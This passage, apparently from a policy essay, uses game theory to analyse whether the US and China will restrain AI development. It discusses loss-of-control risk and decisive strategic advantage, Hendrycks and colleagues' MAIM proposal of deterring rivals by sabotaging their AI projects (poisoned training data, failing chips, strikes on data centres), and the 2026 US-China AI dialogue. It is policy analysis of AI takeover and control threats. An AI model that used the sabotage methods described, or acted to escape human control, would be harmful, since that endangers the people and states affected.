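If B refrains, A does better by refraining too. If B builds, A does better by building, even though a second project raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 19%. A gets −19 by building but −37 by refraining, because refraining while B builds leaves A exposed to both B's mistakes and B's success.

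Here neither country wants to build as long as it is confident that the other is not building, whereas in the repeated-encounter example each side was tempted to break a mutual agreement. Reliable verification might therefore sustain restraint without any threat of punishment. But if each country expects the other to build, both will build and end up much worse off than if neither had.

The outcome also depends on what each government believes about the danger. With these payoffs, a country that puts the chance below 3.8% will build regardless of what its rival does, and one that puts it above 30% will refrain regardless. A country between those figures will do what it expects its rival to do. Suppose A believes the chance is 10% but B believes it is 2%. B will build regardless, so A will build too, even though it expects to lose 19. One optimistic government can therefore start a race that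 the other considers disastrous. Evidence that raised B's estimate could do more to prevent the race than a pledge from A.

Royse's comparison with poison therefore supports a ban only if the main competitors agree that the danger is high. Officials may agree after a serious accident, or after tests that both sides trust. As with any other weapon, a defender of the strong version would need evidence of that agreement that predates any treaty.

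### If a lead would be decisive

The example set the harm of being left behind at 30, and many people who favour racing would put it higher. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. It might locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that prevented retaliation. In the example, a government that considers such a defeat as bad as losing control of AI will answer a rival's project with its own, whatever the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might accept a chance of disaster above 10%.

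They also think it implausible that the great powers would all agree to halt AI development, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking. They argue that without verification, each side would continue in secret. But they do not conclude that the United States should race, because in their view an openly declared American project to build superintelligence would be visible from space, and China would respond before it succeeded.

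Their alternative is deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would first spy on the project, then secretly damage it. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might make the chips fail more often. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Each government would expect this response and so would not try to gain dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that sabotage is easy enough for this deterrent to exist already. Burying a large data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out spies or hackers.

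Ordinary retaliation comes too late against a weapon that wins the war at once, but sabotage under MAIM would come before the weapon was finished. MAIM would also restrain the development of a technology because rivals thought it powerful, which is the opposite of what the popular version of the claim predicts. This would not contradict Royse's own thesis, which concerns weapons that states give up voluntarily.

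The history that Hendrycks and colleagues cite gives mixed support for MAIM. The United States, they mention, seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran kept enriching uranium. States have evidently sometimes let a rival acquire a decisive weapon instead of risking a war to stop it.

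*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence a promising alternative to racing, but expects it to slow AI progress, not stop it permanently. It also warns of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. A government would also find it hard to decide when to act, because it would have to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial project while its rival tried to hide the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so their proposal also depends on verification.

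### What states gave up in 2026

In September 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Washington, the United States and China took a first joint step by agreeing to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the agreement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting would take place by November.

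Neither government gave up any AI system, chip or training run under this agreement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is direct evidence that he saw the lead as valuable and restrictions as a threat to it, as the strong version predicts a leader would.

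On 10 November, shortly before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would lead the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods could give away some technical knowledge, but Bessent did not propose that either country stop or delay anything.

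The strong version predicts this dialogue, but so does the tendency version, because supporters of either would expect rivals to begin with the measures that require the least sacrifice. Both governments gain from a warning channel, since neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack, so agreeing to one required no sacrifice. Such measures could still matter later. If both sides came to trust the same tests, and the tests showed that new systems were hard to control, the more optimistic government might raise its estimate of the danger. In the example, that could turn a race into mutual restraint without either side becoming less selfish.

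American chip controls have had a more tangible effect than the dialogue, since the Huawei case shows that they can deprive a foreign company of technology it wants. They fit the great-power version's prediction that a leader will restrict others before it restricts itself. But that version also predicts that strong states will press their bans on weak ones, and China is a rival great power. China has also not accepted the controls as a shared rule, and is expanding its own chip production.

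A company may also pause its own training or hold back a new system, but that is not restraint by a state. The company loses time and income to its competitors, while its country loses little if other domestic companies carry on. The company can also usually start again when it chooses. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses by the industry cannot end the competition between governments. A company that stops because it can't control its own system is more like the army endangered by its own poison than a state renouncing a useful weapon. A pause would become state restraint if the government ordered it or prevented other companies from taking over the work.

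The next agreement may also require states to give up just as little. Washington and Beijing could set a limit on training runs that is higher than anything either country plans, much as China could accept a ceiling of 700 missiles and bombers that it is unlikely to reach. They could also jointly keep advanced chips from terrorists, which would fit the great-power version of the claim because they would give up little. It would be much stronger evidence against the strong version if one of them, under an agreement with the other, stopped a training run that its companies could afford and its armed forces wanted.
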